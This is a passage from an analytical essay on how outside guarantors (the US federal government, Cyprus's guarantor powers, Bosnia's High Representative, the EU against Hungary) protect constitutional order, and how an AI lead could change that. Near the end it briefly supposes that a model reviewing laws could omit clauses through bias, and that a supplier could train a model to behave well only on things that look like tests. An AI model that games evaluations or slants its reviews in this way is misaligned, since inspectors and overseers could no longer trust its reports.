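| US federal government, for each state | Recognise a state's government or replace it | Congress or the president |
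| Britain, Greece and Turkey, for Cyprus | Act to restore the 1960 constitution | Any one of them, after consulting the others |
| High Representative in Bosnia | Impose laws and remove officials | The High Representative alone |
| European Union, Article 7 | Suspend a member's voting rights | All the other members must find a breach |
| European Union, budget conditionality | Withhold EU money | 15 of 27 governments, with 65% of the population |
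| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Rule that a state has violated rights | A majority of its judges |

The US Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government. In 1842 Rhode Island had two rival governments, one under a colonial charter that gave the vote mainly to landowners, the other under a constitution that reformers had drafted without permission. President John Tyler backed the charter government, and in *Luther v. Borden* (1849) the Supreme Court left it to Congress and the president to decide which government of a state was legitimate. After the Civil War, Congress relied partly on the guarantee to replace Southern state governments. But from 1890 Southern states adopted constitutions designed to stop black citizens from voting, and Congress never used the guarantee against them. The guarantee also does not protect against capture of the federal government,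 because the federal government is the guarantor.

In Cyprus, one guarantor organised the capture and another used it to take territory. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone if they failed to agree, but only to restore the constitutional order. On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios on behalf of the military government in Athens. Turkey asked Britain, which had bases on the island, to act jointly, but Britain declined. Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Within days the military government in Athens fell, and in Cyprus the president installed by the coup resigned and Makarios's lawful deputy took over. Turkey still launched a second offensive in August and occupied more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. It says it was protecting Turkish Cypriots, who had been shut out of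 the constitutional order for a decade.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cannot send troops or withhold money. In a June 2021 advisory opinion, it found that politicians have no human right to re-election, rejecting the argument that Latin American judges had used to remove term limits. In October 2024 it ruled that Nicaragua had violated the political rights of Fabio Gadea, who had run against President Daniel Ortega thirteen years earlier. Ortega ignored the ruling. In early 2025 Nicaragua lengthened the presidential term to six years and made Ortega's wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president.

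The advisory opinion had more effect in Bolivia. The constitutional tribunal relied on it in December 2023 to reject the reasoning of its own 2017 ruling in favor of Evo Morales, and he did not get onto the ballot in 2025. The judges may also have had a political motive, since Morales had fallen out with the sitting president.

### Bosnia's High Representative

The High Representative supervises the 1995 Dayton Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international bodies, gave the office its "Bonn powers" to impose laws and remove officials. As High Representative, Paddy Ashdown used them about 430 times between 2002 and 2006, according to Ilanković in *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt*.

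Even these powers depend on local enforcement. In 2023 the assembly of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority half of the country, passed laws to block the authority of the Constitutional Court and the High Representative, Christian Schmidt. Schmidt annulled the laws and made it a crime to disobey his office, but Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, signed them anyway. *Bosnia in Deadlock as Serbs Strain for Exit* recounts that a state court convicted Dodik in February 2025. He lost an appeal that August and then the presidency. The guarantor's decision was enforced, but this took two years and required Bosnian judges who were willing to apply it.

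The office was more vulnerable to its own backers. The United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik in October 2025. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026 and later admitted that American pressure had contributed, according to DPA's *Bosnia's international envoy quits after 'enormous' US pressure* (2026). A German newspaper report cited in Daily Sabah's *International envoy for Bosnia quits under reported US pressure* linked that pressure to a €1.5 billion pipeline for American gas. The pipeline requires a settlement over who owns state property, which the next High Representative could greatly influence.

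The governments on the council's steering board then failed to agree on a successor. The Atlantic Council's *Bosnia’s high representative succession dispute exposes a deeper transatlantic rift* reports that Washington backed an Italian diplomat and wanted a weaker office, while many European governments preferred a French one who would press for the reforms Bosnia needs to join the EU. On 30 June the board put Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, in charge temporarily with the full Bonn powers. The Democratization Policy Council's *Following High Rep Schmidt’s announced departure, it’s not a time for Europe+* had warned in May that the United States could gain control of the office in this way.

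Crishock was still acting head on 2 December, according to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026). By then, Republika Srpska's assembly was demanding that foreign judges leave Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Crishock replied that anyone who wanted this should propose a constitutional amendment. Ilanković, writing for a Hungarian institute, argues that the office's authority always came from Western unity and that this unity has collapsed. The analysis is hostile to the office, but the events of 2026 support it on this point.

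### The European Union and Hungary

The European Parliament opened the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in September 2018. Twenty-one of the other 26 governments would have to agree to find a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Hungary could lose its vote only if all 26 found a serious and persistent breach. The governments held hearings but never voted on either finding. Poland, which was under the same procedure, promised to protect Hungary, and Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, made a similar promise after Polish voters changed their government in 2023. If each of 26 governments independently has only a 3 per cent chance of shielding the accused, the chance that at least one will do so is 55 per cent.

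Withholding money was easier because no single government could veto it. A regulation on budget conditionality, in force since 2021, lets the EU suspend payments if breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, started proceedings under the regulation against Hungary in April 2022, and the member governments suspended about €6.3 billion that December. The Commission also held back other money under the rules of individual funds.

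| Money | Amount withheld | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion funds, for poorer regions | Nearly €22bn from 2022, including the €6.3bn | €10.2bn became available in December 2023 |
| The part under budget conditionality | €6.3bn | €2.1bn expired, and €4.2bn was freed in October 2026 |
| Post-pandemic recovery fund | €5.8bn in 2022, later over €10bn | The Commission cleared part of €10bn in November 2026 |

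To get the money, Orbán's government set up an anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, and gave a council of judges more power over the courts. The Commission then opened access to €10.2 billion, while €6.35 billion stayed blocked under budget conditionality, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). But in December 2024 the Commission found that a new law did too little about conflicts of interest on the boards of public interest trusts, which run many Hungarian universities (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*). A resolution of the European Parliament (2025) cited the Commission's finding that Hungary had made no progress on any of the previous year's key recommendations except one. Hungary also chose to pay €1 million a day from June 2024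 rather than obey a ruling on asylum.

The new government moved much faster. Magyar took office on 9 May 2026, and by 29 May he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion of the €17.6 billion still blocked (Racz (2026), *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*). The terms included joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget (The Brussels Times, *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms*). EU governments approved a new recovery plan on 10 July, seven weeks before the deadline for using the money (Bonini (2026)).

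In October they lifted the budget measures and restored Hungarian universities' access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research programme. The Hungarian government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament who visited Budapest that month, judged that the reforms largely met the conditions but their effect in practice remained to be seen (Freund, in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, 2026). In November the Commission cleared only part of the recovery payment (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

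### Pressure from outside or voters inside

Hungarian voters ended Fidesz's control. Eight years of Article 7 proceedings and more than three years of frozen EU funds had brought limited reforms, but Fidesz had kept the constitution, the electoral system and the offices it had filled. In Poland, too, voters replaced the government before the Commission released the country's frozen funds and closed its Article 7 case in 2024.

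The money may still have helped the opposition. The €17.6 billion equalled about 8 per cent of Hungary's annual output, and Magyar had campaigned on a promise to recover the suspended funds, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026). Nobody has measured how many votes this won. Tisza's lead was probably too large for the funds to explain its victory, but they could explain its two-thirds majority if they swayed one voter in twenty.

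For most of Orbán's time in power, however, EU money helped Fidesz. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued in 2020 that the EU had sustained elected autocrats by funding their patronage, protecting them through its party alliances, and letting unhappy citizens leave through its open borders. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right alliance, until 2021.

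Tisza now belongs to the same alliance. In autumn 2026 the EPP Group declared in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary was no longer breaching the EU's values. In December the Socialists slowed the attempt to close the case (Euronews, *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny*, 2026). Both groups have partisan reasons for their positions. But there is a good argument for keeping some pressure on Hungary, because Tisza has yet to write its new constitution and electoral law, and the EU has already agreed to release most of the money.

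### Vetoes and retaliation

A state that belongs to the body guaranteeing its constitution can bargain with the other members. Hungary has about 2 per cent of the EU's population, but many EU decisions need its consent. In December 2022 the Commission wanted to suspend €7.5 billion in funding for Hungary. Governments reduced this to €6.3 billion in a deal in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on companies. A year later the Commission gave Hungary access to €10.2 billion the day before a summit on Ukraine's membership talks, which Orbán could have blocked. The Commission said Hungary had met the legal conditions, but the European Parliament suspected a political bargain and sued. Hungary's veto also delayed a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by two months, according to Liboreiro's *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial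 veto* (2026).

A guarantee that requires every guarantor to agree often fails when it is needed, but one that any guarantor can use alone invites abuse, as in Cyprus. Suppose there are five independent guarantors, each with a 10 per cent chance of wanting to intervene without good reason and a 10 per cent chance of refusing when intervention is justified.

| How many must agree | Chance of a wrongful intervention | Chance of no intervention when one is justified |
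|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five guarantors to agree is a sensible compromise for a penalty such as withholding money. A wrongful invasion does far more harm, so an invasion should require more of them to agree. The figures are too optimistic if all five guarantors depend on one ally or one AI supplier.

### When the captured state leads in AI

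The EU could put pressure on Hungary because Hungary wanted EU money. A country that led the world in AI might need little from any guarantor, and the guarantor might need its models. For example, a faction that captured the US government could threaten any country that objected with a ban like that of June 2026, which barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. A guarantor that would lose 5 per cent of its output without those models is unlikely to impose sanctions that would cost the other side 2 per cent.

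Outsiders would still have some leverage through the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the leading AI processors. Cutting off supplies would slow the construction of new data centres but leave existing ones running, so it might take a year or more to have a serious effect. A single chamber can amend a constitution in far less time.

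A captured company may be easier to punish, since other countries can fine it or close their markets to it. Its home government could do more, but that government may rely on the company for its army or tax system. A small state that hosts the company's data centres would be in an even weaker position.

A guarantor could also depend on the faction's AI to learn what is happening. Inspectors who had to check more than 100 amended laws in a few months would want a model to read them, and a biased one could leave out an important clause. The inspectors could use models from rival suppliers and test each one by planting texts with known defects. This would catch crude bias, but a supplier might train a model to behave well on anything that looked like a test.

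If the guarantor itself has the decisive advantage, the country it protects has no good way to resist it. The guarantor could use AI to identify which local politicians to back, sway voters towards them, and fabricate evidence of a capture. Bosnia shows that guarantors have commercial interests even without such tools. A narrower mandate would limit the damage. For example, a guarantor might be allowed to suspend an amendment until the next election, with observers from other countries, but not to write laws or choose officials.

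### Mutual verification and shared access

Some proposals aim to stop any state from secretly gaining a decisive lead. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could store occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could check whether a country had kept to agreed limits. Arms control offers a precedent in the New START treaty, which let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

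Inspections by outside guarantors might reveal a large secret training run. They would be much less useful against a government that used a permitted model to choose which legislators to bribe, because this use takes little computing power and looks like ordinary office work.

Sharing access to the best models would address the lead itself. Several states could each hold a copy on their own territory, so that no government could cut off the others. But each copy adds a risk of theft, and the strongest models may help people make weapons. States could instead encrypt the copies and split the key among five countries, any three of which could unlock them. With the same chances as in the example, at least three of the five would conspire to misuse the models 0.9 per cent of the time.

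An agreement that shared models only among governments would not help the opposition in a captured state. To protect a constitution, it would also have to let opposition parties, courts and journalists use models hosted abroad without their own government's permission. A government that controlled the country's internet connections could try to block access to these models, but other members could treat that as a breach and respond before the faction held its final vote.
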